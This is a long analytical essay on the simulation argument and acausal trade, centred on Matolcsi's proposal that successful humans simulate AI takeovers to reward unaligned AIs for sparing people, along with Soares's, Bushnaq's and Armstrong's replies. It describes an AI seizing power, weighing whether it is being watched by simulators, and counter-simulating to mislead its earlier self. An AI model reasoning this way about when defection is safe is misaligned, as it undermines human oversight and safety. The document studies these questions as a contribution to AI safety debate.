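A defender of the simulation argument can reply that Lermen asks for too much, because the argument requires many simulations but no particular motive for running them. Carlsmith's thesis gives the most careful version of this defence. He avoids Bostrom's estimates of future computing power, because someone who suspects she is in a simulation has reason to distrust them. Instead, he argues directly that you can't be confident that most people with experiences broadly like yours are in simulations and also be confident that you aren't. If simulated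 people outnumber unsimulated ones by 999,999 to one in some possible world, your probability of being in that world and unsimulated can be at most one in a million. If you think there is only a 20% chance that the world is like that, the limit is one in five million.

To support this, Carlsmith imagines that you are a scientist in a white room, about to press a button. If you are unsimulated, the button will create a billion simulated people with experiences exactly like yours, each with an identical button. If you are simulated, it will do nothing. He says he would be uneasy pressing the button while sure that he was the original. He would feel the same if each copy saw slightly different specks of light, so the experiences don't have to match exactly.

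The simulated beings may not even have to be human. In another case, your government promises to simulate a billion civilisations of squid people and no humans. You know you aren't a squid, but some other species might have simulated humans whose governments make the same announcement, so you would have no reason to think you were more likely to be unsimulated than simulated by such a species. Carlsmith finds this conclusion counterintuitive, but his best guess is that it's correct. If he is right, the argument also applies to simulators who aren't curious about their own ancestors.

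The defence also helps show how several weak motives could add up. One commenter on Grace's post suggested that a civilisation that was bad at philosophy might simulate others and copy their results. Another thought that advanced AI models might produce simulations as a side effect of ordinary use, even if nobody wanted them. If ten possible motives each had an independent 5% chance of producing enough simulations to outnumber unsimulated people like us, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%. But the chances may not be independent, because a widespread moral objection or a more efficient source of information could rule out several motives at once.

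So the defence succeeds against the complaint that the argument privileges one motive, but it leaves you, like TOM, not knowing what your simulator wants. Carlsmith's argument also doesn't show that the simulations exist. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that most people like her are in simulations, and almost no chance that she is, has to revise one of these figures. She could accept a 20% chance of being in one, or decide that the simulations are much less likely than she had thought. Carlsmith thinks that choosing the second option merely to avoid the conclusion is dogmatic, but he doesn't claim to know what she should conclude. Independent doubts about motive, like Lermen's, would be a better reason to choose it. Harris gives such a reason in arguing that mature civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their history.

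In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects an earlier step in the defence, the assumption that you should spread your confidence evenly over everyone whose experiences match yours. Some physical theories predict huge numbers of Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance from random fluctuations and may briefly have experiences just like ours. If you spread your confidence evenly, you must conclude that you are probably one of them, but then you can no longer trust the physics that led you to believe in them. Schwarz concludes that situations where our ordinary methods fail deserve very little probability from the start, even if many people are in them. He also asks why we should think we know anything about simulators' aims, or assume that anyone is running the simulations at all.

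If everyone in the white room followed Schwarz's advice, the original would be right and a billion copies would be wrong, which is awkward for his view. But the scientist knows what the machine does and has evidence that it exists, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about a distant superintelligence. So one could reasonably side with Carlsmith about the white room and still think it very unlikely that distant superintelligences have simulated most people like us.

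### Would the outside world resemble ours?

All these estimates rely on physics and computer science learned from the world we observe. In an online discussion of simulations, a commenter objected that if this world is simulated, the physics outside it, and perhaps even the logic, could be entirely different. Assuming that the simulation matches base reality would privilege one hypothesis among many.

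Carlsmith's thesis shows how strongly Bostrom's version depends on the simulators' universe matching ours. Suppose you are 99% sure of Bostrom's computing estimates and, if they are right, give a one-third chance to being in a simulation. That puts 33% on being simulated with the estimates right. Even if you put the entire remaining 1% on being simulated with the estimates wrong, they are right in 33 of the 34 cases in which you are simulated. So if you are simulated, you would be about 97% sure of how computers work in a universe you had never seen.

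Another participant defended the match by appealing to motive. A civilisation that wants to predict its neighbours before meeting them would have to reproduce the physics they share, or its predictions would be useless. Given that motive, we should expect a close match, so assuming one adds very little to the hypothesis. But a simulator looking for entertainment might prefer different laws, so the match is only as likely as the motive that explains it. A third participant pointed out that arguments relying on a vast universe full of simulators no longer apply if the outside world is small and unlike ours.

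The objector also described a scenario in which the usual moral advice would be wrong. Humans in base reality build a friendly AI and ask it to recreate many past eras. Some of the recreated civilisations build hostile AIs, and the humans replace each of those simulations with a paradise. If we were in one of the recreated eras, deliberately building a hostile AI would lead to the best outcome. The objector said he could imagine hundreds of other scenarios. The participant who had defended the match thought we are also in base reality somewhere, and advised him to choose his actions for their effects there.

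## Could a future civilisation buy influence by running enough simulations?

Most of the simulators in these arguments are strangers whose wishes we would have to guess. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (September 2024), David Matolcsi proposes one that would publish its wishes in advance. He suggests that humans who build a superintelligence that shares their aims should use a little of their wealth to protect humans elsewhere who fail to do so. An unaligned AI (one with aims of its own) that has just taken over its world would decide whether to comply.

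### Ten planets for one

The successful humans would simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. In each simulation an unaligned AI takes over, and the humans outside watch what it does. To pass their test, it has to stop anyone building another dangerous AI, leave its own humans alive and free, and rewrite its code so that it will never harm them. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation, and it fails if it starts running tests to find out. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails can expect at most a server to run on.

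The simulations only have to fool a young AI that hasn't yet built much smarter successors. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, Matolcsi suggests using real planets surrounded by fake stars, where life would evolve and build AI under observation. He would also vary the reward. An AI that killed many people but left others permanently free might get two planets, and one that improved the Earth in ways its people accepted might get twenty.

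Suppose the AI wants only paperclips in the real universe and values every planet equally. Let q be its probability of being in one of these simulations. If it is, sparing its humans gains ten planets and gives up nothing real. If it isn't, sparing them loses one planet. The expected gain is 10q − (1 − q), or 11q − 1 planets, so the AI should spare them if q is above one in eleven, about 9%. If q is 90%, it can expect to gain 8.9 planets.

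Commenters doubted that the future humans would deliver the reward. One compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever gets rich. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour such a vow if it committed him to only a hundred-millionth of his fortune. Another comment suggested that a young AI, unable to tell whether the humans would deliver the reward, would put the chance at one half. At those odds the reward is worth five planets on average, and the break-even value of q rises to about 17%.

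The number of simulations matters less than the total number of planets they give to AIs. Let p be the share of civilisations that succeed and s the number of simulations each of them runs. For every civilisation there are then, on average, sp simulated takeovers and 1 − p real ones, so q is sp/(sp + 1 − p). Substituting this into the AI's calculation shows that it should spare its humans if 10sp is greater than 1 − p. The left side is the total number of planets given to AIs in simulations, and the right side is the total number lost by sparing people in real takeovers. One simulation that gives ten million planets therefore has the same effect on the AI's choice as a million simulations that give ten each. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that adds up paperclips everywhere. He would still run the million simulations, because another kind of AI might respond to the number of its copies, whether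 or not it should.

### Would the AI think of these simulators?

Matolcsi writes that his plan could fail if there are "just too many possible simulators" with too many different goals. The AI might then ignore them all, or obey the one that seemed most likely, who might not care about humans. He can't rule this out, but he thinks it quite unlikely that many other hypotheses about who is simulating Earth are as probable as the hypothesis that a successful humanity is doing it.

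His first reason is that an AI asking who would simulate a takeover of Earth will naturally think of Earth's own descendants. The human ones have at least as good a motive to run the simulation as anyone else, since some of them may remember being afraid that an AI would kill their families. His second reason is that the AI can read his post, which is evidence that civilisations like ours make such offers. TOM had no such evidence about EGBERT. An AI on Earth is causally connected to people who say what they would reward, and it can use what they say to infer what similar people elsewhere would reward.

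Nate Soares argued the opposite in an earlier essay on decision theory. He saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans. They might equally reward it for being very good at pursuing its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. He thought people imagined kind simulators because they wanted things to turn out well. His objection is that they are privileging the hypothesis, and Matolcsi's evidence is a partial answer to it.

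The effect of other simulators depends on what they want. Suppose the AI assigns a 10% probability to being in base reality, 10% to being in a human-run simulation and 80% to being in simulations whose owners don't care what it does. It should still spare its humans, because it expects to gain one planet and lose a tenth of one by doing so. But if simulators who give ten planets to an AI that takes everything were as likely as the human ones, the two rewards would cancel, as EGBERT's and EGBERT-2's did, leaving only the expected loss from sparing its humans in base reality.

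A commenter suggested rivals with a better claim than corkscrew lovers. Crows, whales or crocodiles might have had descendants that built superintelligences. In his invented figures, the ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of producing a civilisation that succeeded with AI, while only 0.01% of worlds produce successful humans, so crocodile worlds would outnumber successful human ones by 2,000 to one. Matolcsi replied, about crows, that he wouldn't expect many humans to simulate worlds where crows build industry and then reward the crows for treating baboons well. People today worry about losing to AI, but no crow worried 50 million years ago about losing to the primates. His reply gives a reason to think few crocodile civilisations would bid to influence how a young AI treats humans, although they might want something else from it.

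Matolcsi thinks the same reasoning should make us suspect that we are in a simulation ourselves. He draws almost no practical conclusion from this. If his scenario is right, the simulators are testing the AI, and humans have no clear best guess about what the simulators want from them. His only suggestion is that the simulators might value ordinary morality.

### What decision theory doesn't provide

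Soares wrote his essay to rebut the suggestion that an unaligned AI might leave humanity a few stars out of a cooperative spirit. People who suggested this reasoned that agents following timeless or updateless decision theory can cooperate without contact. Soares answered that such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants, so it would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

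Soares then imagined a person who has a paperclip maximiser locked in a box and offers to release it in return for half the universe. She studies its code, doesn't fully understand it, and puts the chance that it will keep its word at 50%. That gives her a quarter of the universe on average, so she opens the box. But she would also have opened it for a traitor that looked the same to her, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise. For the AI to have a reason to keep it, her decision has to depend on whether this particular AI would do so. Soares thought that anyone who understood an AI well enough for that could probably build one that shared their aims and skip the bargain.

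He also considered a plan in which the AI hands over half the universe and the humans use their half to simulate the AI and reward it. If the AI keeps everything, it gets one universe of paperclips. If it gives up half and the humans give back 1% of a universe, it gets 0.51. Matolcsi agrees that this can't work. His own plan avoids this problem because the reward comes from worlds where humans never lost control, and because he asks for one planet and offers ten.

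The last plan the essay criticises is to create many copies of the AI and give them bad experiences unless it obeys. Soares calls this a threat and expects a sensible AI to refuse it, since an agent that gives in to threats attracts more of them. Matolcsi agrees about threats and tries to avoid making one by ensuring that even an uncooperative AI is better off for having existed. Soares objects that an AI that cares about the average experience of its copies would prefer that the humans had never made the offer, and so would still treat it as a threat.

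### Seventy-five coin tosses

Soares also doubted that the successful humans would have enough resources to make the payments. On the many-worlds view, random quantum events divide the world into branches of different weight. Suppose that turning failure into success would require 75 even-odds quantum events to all turn out in our favour. Successful branches would then have about 2^-75 of the weight of the failed ones, or one part in 4 × 10^22. By Soares's rough figure, the part of the universe we could ever reach contains about 10^24 star systems. Even if the successful humans gave away all of them, they could give only about 26 for each failed world, or less than one if success required 80 such events.

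He later explained that 75 was roughly the point at which a star becomes unaffordable, not an estimate of our position. His best guess was that if Earth is doomed, saving it from here would take more than 75 such events, though he had not thought about it in detail.

This can be true even for someone who gives humanity a 20% chance. Suppose someone tossed a coin last year and sealed it in a box. You are 50-50 about which way it landed, but it shows the same face in nearly every branch from today. Similarly, the difficulty of building a safe AI may already be fixed by facts we don't know, so that humanity succeeds in nearly every branch from here or in almost none.

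Matolcsi replied that the branches needn't start from today. Worlds that separated from ours 200 years ago could also contain people who feared AI, survived it and decided to help others. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt used Soares himself as an example. He argued that Soares's birth depended on quantum chance a few decades ago. If the chance of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion (about 2^-33) higher without Soares, then a handful of quantum events at that time could change humanity's prospects by far more than 2^-75.

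Soares agreed that rerolling who gets born could make a large difference, but he thought the survivors in a branch that separated long ago would have many more failed worlds to care about, and less reason to care about ours. Matolcsi answered that there would be more surviving branches too, and that only the ratio of successes to failures matters. His answer works if the survivors are willing to help any failed world, but not if they want to save only people very like themselves, since most of those people died.

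The successful civilisations also have to compensate the AI for more than the loss of one planet, because an AI that takes care not to make the Earth uninhabitable may need longer to build its first space probes. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one five-billionth of the reachable universe becomes unreachable every year. Allowing for competition from aliens as well, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than a hundred-millionth of the AI's resources. If half of all civilisations succeed, they can make up for this loss with a hundred-millionth of their own resources, but if only one in a billion succeeds, even all their resources would not be enough. Matolcsi says that he made up the figure of ten planets and that the successful humans would set the compensation according to the odds of success, but they can do so only if those odds are not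 too low.

### Which AI would they simulate?

Soares's other main objection was that the simulators would probably simulate the wrong AIs. They can't observe the worlds where humans failed, so they have to draw AIs from some probability distribution. If that distribution has an entropy of N bits, there are in effect about 2^N AIs to choose from, and any given AI has only about a 2^-N chance of being in a single simulation.

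According to Soares, an AI that sees a world with an orderly history should therefore assign a probability of about P × 2^-N to being in a simulation, where P is the probability that it is in an ordinary physical branch. The simulators can make up for this only by running exponentially many simulations. If N is 100, they need about 10^30. By one commenter's rough count of particles, the observable universe contains matter for about 10^30 Earths, so nobody could give away ten planets per simulation.

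He used the example of a gas to explain why N might be large. Someone squeezes a gas into one corner of a box and releases it, and long afterwards it fills the whole box. It is easy to invent an arrangement of the particles that fits the present temperature and pressure, but extremely hard to invent one that would also return to the original corner if time ran backwards, as the real one would.

Suppose the box holds 100 gas particles that all began in the left half. The full box allows 2^100 times as many arrangements as the left half does. The laws of motion carry each starting arrangement to exactly one later arrangement, so only one in 2^100 of the arrangements that look plausible today could have come from the left half. Reconstructing the gas as it was ten minutes ago and running it forward doesn't help, because the gas had already spread out by then, so the simulation would have to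 start when all the particles were still in the left half.

Future humans would face the same problem with history. They could invent any number of plausible Earths on which an AI takes over, but physics would have produced very few of them with any noticeable weight. Soares thought even a mature superintelligence might easily be left with 1,000 bits more uncertainty than the laws of physics require.

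### Does the penalty fall on both sides?

Matolcsi answered that the AI can't do this any better than the simulators can. It sees a particular planet with a particular history, but it doesn't know which of the plausible histories are real either. Before looking, it would have put the chance of seeing exactly this world at about 2^-N if the world was real, and about the same if it was simulated. Because the two chances are about equal, they cancel, and the AI should keep the odds it started with.

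In his example, half of all civilisations succeed with AI, and each of those runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. Out of 100 civilisations, 50 fail and produce 50 real takeovers, while the other 50 run 100 simulated ones. A young AI that knows only these figures should put its chance of being in a simulation at 100 in 150, or two-thirds. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes and that one of them is called Sam Altman. Each fact is as unexpected in a simulation as outside one, so the AI's estimate should stay at two-thirds.

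The cancellation is exact only if the AI can't tell a merely plausible world from a real one. If it can do so slightly, and what it sees is 2^k times as likely in base reality as in a simulation, it gains k bits of evidence that it is real. The table starts from Matolcsi's odds of two to one and uses his payment of ten planets for one.

| Bits of evidence that the world is real | Chance of being in a simulation | Expected gain from sparing humans, in planets |
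|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | +6.3 |
| 3 | 20.0% | +1.2 |
| 5 | 5.9% | −0.4 |
| 10 | 0.2% | −1.0 |

Just over four bits is enough to reverse the decision. The simulators could compensate for ten bits by running about a thousand times as many simulations, but they couldn't compensate for the 1,000 bits that Soares had in mind.

Soares's argument therefore assumes that the AI can recognise which histories physics favours, while Matolcsi's assumes that it can't, at least when it decides. Matolcsi's assumption seems safer for an AI that has only just taken over, because to recognise those histories it would have to know more about the range of real civilisations than our descendants would with galaxies full of computers. The assumption also explains why Matolcsi's rules require the AI to bind itself while it is young and forbid it to investigate first.

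He offered a simpler case in which only two AIs exist, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One is in base reality and the other is in an alien simulation that doesn't resemble base reality. God tells both of them this and describes the payment of ten planets for one. Each should give up its planet, for an expected gain of 4.5 planets, even though the aliens never copied the real AI. Soares replied that the case depends on God saying there are only two AIs. A real AI gets no such assurance and has to work out how much weight the simulated worlds deserve.

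### The shortest description of a simulated AI

The LessWrong user dxu argued that the penalty doesn't cancel, assuming that the AI uses a simplicity prior. One kind of program that reproduces the AI's observations models the branching universe and picks out the AI's branch and its location there. Another kind models the same universe, picks out a branch that contains a spacefaring civilisation, and then locates a particular simulation inside it. The second kind needs an extra step, so it is longer and gets less weight.

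Matolcsi replied that both programs have to specify a place and time, one on Earth and the other at a server on another planet, and he saw no reason why the second should need a longer description. If the computer was the problem, the successful humans could let life evolve on a distant planet and watch from space. A prior that favours short descriptions gives no reason to prefer our planet to that one.

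dxu had also considered adding up all the programs of the second kind. He argued that this wouldn't help, because simulations come later in history, when there are exponentially more branches to choose from, and few of those branches contain a simulation of exactly this AI. The first part of that argument is weak. If a branch splits into a million later ones, each has a millionth of its weight, but together they have all of it. What counts is the share of later branches that contain the right simulation, and that share is small only for the reason Soares had already given. Soares made the same connection, saying that with 2^N simulations to choose from, it takes N extra bits to say which one the AI is in.

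The AI can't compute the universe from the Big Bang onwards to check whether its own history has the shorter description. Soares thought it should assume so anyway, because the alternative resembles believing that one is a Boltzmann brain. Imaginary AIs that made the same assumption would be wrong, but he pointed out that they don't exist, so the rule misleads nobody. He admitted that this felt like an inelegant trick. His argument also doesn't account for the AIs that the simulators do run, which exist too. In Matolcsi's example, if all existing AIs concluded that they were real, two out of every three would be mistaken.

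### The bet

Frustrated by the exchange, Matolcsi proposed that they choose one or three judges they both trusted and bet $100 on whose side the judges would take. Soares was willing to bet if they could agree on three judges and the terms. The judges never ruled, but while the two were working out the details in private, Soares conceded the point about entropy. Matolcsi later wrote that preparing statements for a panel had made the discussion much more productive.

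Soares conceded for two reasons. First, the simulators and their simulations exist in a branch with substantial weight, however uncertain the simulators are about what happened elsewhere. Second, the simulators needn't invent a sample, since they could wait until an alien species in their region was about to launch an unaligned AI and use that. He added that even if the simulators' distribution were very spread out, AIs that couldn't tell the difference should accept the trade, because AIs as a group would end up with more resources.

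Another commenter disagreed, arguing that most worlds the simulators might invent would look wrong to an ideal reasoner, so an ideal reasoner in a real world could conclude that its world was real. He acknowledged that a reasoner with limited computing power couldn't do this, and he wasn't sure how much of his argument applied to such a reasoner. Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence would be hard, but thought this no longer mattered if the simulators could use real aliens.

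Soares didn't accept Matolcsi's optimism, though. If the successful humans can find an alien AI in their own region, they have no need to hide from it. They can offer it a star in exchange for a copy of its makers, and AIs that expect such offers will keep copies. Soares thought many of the buyers would have purposes of their own, so people who died in a takeover should expect something strange rather than something nice. He conceded that the share of buyers honouring an agreement was not vanishingly small.

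### Two can play

Lucius Bushnaq raised a different objection in the comments. An AI that wins can also simulate young AIs to reassure its earlier self that humans are probably not watching. These simulations could be short and crude, as long as they fooled a young AI.

Let p be the chance that humans win, s the number of simulations they run if they do, and t the number that a victorious AI runs. On average there are ps human-run simulations and (1 − p)t AI-run ones. Suppose the AI wants its earlier self to give a probability of only p′ to being in a human-run simulation. Leaving out the few unsimulated AIs, it needs

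ps / (ps + (1 − p)t) = p′

When p and p′ are both small, this gives t ≈ s × p/p′, which is Bushnaq's result. If humans win one time in 1,000 and then run a million simulations, an AI aiming for a p′ of 1% needs to run about 100,000, a tenth as many as the humans. Across 1,000 worlds, the one where humans win produces a million simulations and the 999 where an AI wins produce about 100 million. If humans won one time in ten, each AI would need about 11 million simulations, so the side that usually wins has the advantage.

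But an AI that counts planets should make the same decision even if AI-run simulations outnumber the human-run ones. In the same example, the humans give away ten million planets, and sparing people in the 999 real takeovers loses 999 planets. AI-run simulations that offer no reward don't change either figure, so a young AI should still spare its humans even though it is 99% sure that humans aren't running its world. To change this, the victorious AI would have to reward copies that refuse to spare their humans. Matolcsi made a similar point, that offering more than the humans do would take more resources than running the simulations. Such rewards gain nothing for an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips, since it would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway.

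Bushnaq doubted this arms race would happen. He thought a sensible AI would compare total paperclips and ignore the number of simulations. The outcome would then resemble ordinary bargaining. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob in a fight over a pie, they may agree to split it according to their chances of winning, which leaves Bob a sliver. Humanity's sliver might be enough for a billion years of life on Earth, or for only one year.

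### How large is the sliver?

Greenblatt replied that he thought a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to keep humans from being killed. He guessed that evolved life, including aliens, ends up controlling about half of all resources. Even if it controls only a thousandth, a hundred-millionth of all resources is just one part in 100,000 of what it owns.

The plan therefore depends on generosity from species that have never heard of us. Greenblatt suggested that they might treat helping others as insurance. Imagine three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI, whose inhabitants all agree that any species that keeps control will pay to save those that don't. The agreement cuts each species' chance of dying from one in two to one in eight, because a species then dies only if all three lose control. Each would gladly promise a thousandth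 of its future wealth for that reduction in risk.

Soares objected that the competent species would soon discover their competence and then have no reason to share the risk, just as people don't share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that everyone would have wanted to join before learning which kind of species they were, and that an agent following updateless decision theory honours such a deal. Soares also expected the failures to be strongly correlated. If building a safe AI is far harder than species like ours can manage, nearly everyone in the pool fails. In the extreme case where the three planets must all win or all lose, the agreement leaves each species' 50% chance of dying unchanged.

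The human offer also has to compete with other offers to the AI. Soares imagined a distant AI that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if ours turned its last planet into staples. Matolcsi thought such offers would rarely affect the Earth, because an AI that values all planets equally loses by giving up two to gain one, whereas many humans would give up a galaxy in a world where they had won to keep the Earth in a world where they had lost. Other agents may have equally strong attachments, but he expected few to be attached to the Earth, because they have nothing here that they want to protect.

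## Why should an agent care what distant agents want?

In Matolcsi's plan, the humans would give up resources to save people they will never meet, while the AI would comply because it might be in one of their simulations. In acausal trade, by contrast, each agent has to expect the other to reciprocate. So even if someone showed that a particular distant agent exists and wants paperclips, they would still have to explain why you should care what it wants.

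### Three reasons to care

You might value the distant agent's welfare for its own sake. The LessWrong wiki points out that people care about strangers in faraway countries and wish that people long dead had suffered less. Someone can be upset to read that an ancient artefact was destroyed, even if they have also read that it never existed. So it isn't odd to care about what happens in a place you can't reach, or to someone who may not exist.

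If you wanted every agent to get what it wants, you would have a reason to make paperclips for a superintelligence that wants them everywhere, even if it had never thought about you. But agents that detest paperclips would give you the same kind of reason not to make them, so you would again have to estimate how many agents of each kind there are. Few acausal arguments depend on caring about a paperclip maximiser in this way. This kind of care matters more in Matolcsi's plan, where the humans expect nothing back from the people they save.

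A second possible reason is that you expect the other agent's policy to depend on yours. You can then serve its goals without valuing them, but only if it can provide something you want. Someone who cares only about her own village can't gain from anything in another universe, even if its inhabitants reliably keep their bargains.

Finally, you might fear for copies of yourself. If you think you could be one of the copies, self-interest is reason enough to care what distant agents want. If you are sure you are the original, you have a reason only if you care about the copies, and not everyone thinks of a copy as themselves. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares recalls a friend who tossed a quantum coin to decide who would get a treat. The friend lost, and mourned that a different person, in the branch where the coin landed the other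 way, would get to eat it.

| Why you might care | What the distant agent has to do | Where the reason appears |
|---|---|---|
| You value its welfare | Have interests that you can affect | Humans paying to save people in other branches |
| You expect its policy to answer to yours | Predict you and act on the prediction | Trade between agents that value time and space |
| You may be its copy, or care about its copies of you | Run the copies and treat them according to what they do | Nelson's deterrent, and EGBERT's influence over TOM |

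Blackmail can combine the last two reasons. The blackmailer decides whom to threaten by predicting who will give in, and it may threaten to hurt a copy of you.

### What a program gains by serving another goal

The wiki's example of one agent that values time and another that values space shows how trade can work without goodwill. The example avoids treating the agents as people by framing the question as which computer program would produce the most time, on average, across all the worlds where it might run.

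Suppose the time program is equally likely to run in a time-rich world, where it can produce 10 units of time, or in a space-rich one, where it can produce either 1 unit of time or 10 units of space. A program that always produces time averages 5.5 units. If its programmer adds an instruction to produce space in space-rich worlds, the average drops to 5 units of time. But a space program with the matching instruction would produce 10 units of time whenever it ran in a time-rich world, adding 5 on average, for a total of 10.

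This assumes that the space program has the instruction only if the time program does. If the space program would produce time anyway, the time program does better to give nothing and collect 10.5 units. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* adds that choosing a policy in advance lets agents exploit coordination that already exists, but doesn't create any between agents that had never thought about each other. Such agents would first have to start taking account of something they share, such as a common contract.

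A human's choice may have very little connection with what a superintelligence does. Matolcsi suggested that if we decide to spend resources on rescuing other worlds, this is evidence that civilisations more successful than ours will do so too, and so our decision helps save us. Soares compared this to a child who sees a firefighter pull a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. The child and the firefighter may reason a little alike, but the child deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for civilisations that separated from ours long ago, but rejected it for branches that contain genetic copies of people now alive, whose decisions he expected to be fairly strongly correlated with ours.

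### Two agents in separate rooms

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wrote a series of posts to try to understand acausal trade. He modelled distant universes as N separate rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability pᵢ and wants to maximise its own utility function, uᵢ. It can act only in its own room, where it may accept a lower uᵢ to raise another agent's uⱼ. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want.

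Armstrong sets aside infinite worlds and any bargain that agents might have struck before they knew who they would be. He treats a deal as fair if both sides gain the same amount. In his model, an agent that maximises one utility function owes nothing to the agents it could have been.

Suppose you are in one room and another agent is in a second. Helping the other agent takes little of your own utility at first, but more as you go on. Once you have raised its utility by x, raising it by a further small amount lowers yours by x times that amount, so raising it by x in total lowers yours by x²/2. The other agent is in the same position. If you both certainly exist and will match each other's gifts, you should each keep giving until giving slightly more would lose you as much as you would get back, which happens at x = 1. You each give up half a unit of utility and receive one, for a net gain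 of half a unit.

Now suppose each of you assigns only a probability q to the other's existence. Each further unit you give brings back q units on average, so you both stop at x = q. You lose q²/2 for certain. You receive q units with probability q, which is q² on average, so your expected net gain is q²/2.

| Chance that the other agent exists | Size of each gift | Cost of giving it | Expected return | Expected gain |
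|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". Halving q leaves you with a quarter of the gain, because your partner is half as likely to exist and gives half as much if it does.

In the model, you also gain much less from trade if you don't know which distant agent is real. Suppose there are a thousand candidates with different goals, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing and each equally unsure about you. The expected number of partners is still one, but you would give each candidate only a thousandth of a unit. Your expected gain from all thousand deals together would be 0.0005 units, compared with 0.5 from one certain partner. Someone who describes a single agent and treats it as certain therefore exaggerates the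 gain from trade a thousandfold.

That calculation assumes you have to help each candidate separately. On LessWrong, Armstrong considers which goals make trade easier. If one agent likes staples and another likes green objects, both can make green staples with almost no extra effort. Agents with widely shared goals have more potential partners, and simple goals are easier for a stranger to work out. It also matters whether others can serve the goal from a distance. If an agent wants a network whose members all know one another's names, creating a second network in another universe wouldn't help, because its members wouldn't know the names of those in the first.

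An agent that wants as many of some object as possible is easy to trade with, since a distant partner only has to make more of them. An agent that cares about the average quality of those objects might be worse off if a partner made more. Human values may fall somewhere in between. For example, someone who wants there to be many different flourishing people gains less if distant partners keep making copies of people who already exist elsewhere.

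### Partners who cannot know that you exist

So far, we have assumed that two agents are equally likely to expect each other. Armstrong drops this assumption in another LessWrong post. Distant agents know only statistically what the universe contains, perhaps from simulations and estimates of how often life evolves. If you are a very unusual agent, they don't know that, and you can't tell them that you exist or that they should trade with you more.

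Suppose you are certain that your partner exists, but it thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that an agent with your goals exists. It won't give you more than it expects to get back. Even on terms that left it with no gain, you could expect at most about 0.0001 units from the two-room deal, so your certainty about your partner makes hardly any difference.

Finding that you exist might persuade you that agents like you are more common than you had thought. Armstrong points out that only agents of your own type could make the same discovery, so you would trade mainly with them. This does little to help a human who hopes to bargain with a superintelligence.

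An unusual agent also has less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines a population of humans who share one utility function and are about to put a single person in charge. By coincidence they choose you, whose way of making decisions is unrelated to anyone else's. Distant agents base their dealings with humanity on what humans typically do, so you can stop giving them anything without changing what they give. If your goals also differ from other people's, you would gain almost nothing by cooperating. The population can't exploit this by planning to choose someone like you, because the choice would then no longer be a coincidence. Armstrong thinks that if every agent is unusual enough and their goals are distinct enough, there may be no acausal trade.

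### Too many goals to serve

One participant in an online discussion objected more broadly that, as agents become more complex, the number of utility functions they might have grows much faster than anyone's ability to reason about them. If a goal consists of 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10^30 possible goals, and a mind that could study a trillion of them would cover only about one in 10^18. Ten more features would multiply the number of goals by about a thousand. The participant concluded that acausal trade works only in toy problems.

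Armstrong answers that there may be so many potential agents that a lot of trade happens anyway, even though traders can only imagine their partners. The two-room model supports him only in part. With n candidates that each have probability q, the expected gain is nq²/2. If q is one in a thousand, you need a million candidates to gain the half unit that one certain partner would provide, and on average a thousand of them would have to exist. A universe full of real agents therefore makes trade worthwhile in a way that a longer list of possible goals doesn't. Traders could also concentrate on goals that are simple or widely shared, if they knew which goals those were.

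The same participant thought that even the toy problems resemble carrying out a will more than trade. Executors distribute a dead person's property as she wanted, although she can't find out what they do or benefit from it. The law connects her to the executors, much as a shared decision theory is supposed to connect distant agents. But executors can read what she wanted in the will, whereas an acausal trader has to infer what a stranger in another universe wants.

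### Is the total already fixed?

Another participant argued that the many-worlds view rules out acausal trade. On that view, the wave function of the universe evolves deterministically, so the total value across all branches is the same whatever anyone does. An agent that cared about every branch would therefore have no basis for choosing between its options. The participant inferred that a rational agent should care only about its own branch.

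If this argument worked, it would also make caring about one's own surroundings pointless in a single deterministic world. A chess program shows the mistake. Its code and the position on the board determine its next move, but they do so by making the program compare the available moves and pick the best. The comparison is one of the causes of the move, so the program would play worse without it.

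The prisoner's dilemma between two copies illustrates the same point about totals. If physics determines that both will cooperate, the total is $20, and if it determines that both will defect, the total is $2. The total is fixed either way, but a copy that is still deciding doesn't know which total will result. In the discussion, one person replied more generally that nobody is entitled to assume that the rest of the multiverse stays constant and uncorrelated with what she does.

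Soares and Matolcsi argued about a practical version of this question. Matolcsi asked why Soares worked on AI safety if he thought its outcome was probably already settled in nearly every branch, when he could buy mosquito nets and save a predictable number of years of life. Soares asked in return whether someone in a fully deterministic universe should give up on saving it just because the outcome was already determined, even though she didn't know what it was. Ben Pace, another commenter, suggested that they were confusing the share of branches in which something happens with a person's uncertainty about that share. Someone can be sure that the share is close to 0 or 100% and still have good reason to act, because she doesn't know which.

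A better objection from the critic of many-worlds trade is that a returned favour might be a coincidence. In an infinite multiverse, some agent will do what you want just as you do what it wants, but some agent would also do what you want if you did nothing for anyone. Your favour is part of a trade only if agents that want it are more likely to help you when you provide it. If 30% of them would help you either way, having infinitely many helpers gives you no reason to do anything for them.

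### Counting paperclips or counting copies

The third reason to care depends on what an agent values about its copies. Soares argues that running simulations of an AI gives it no good reason to obey, whether it cares about the outside world or about the experience of its copies.

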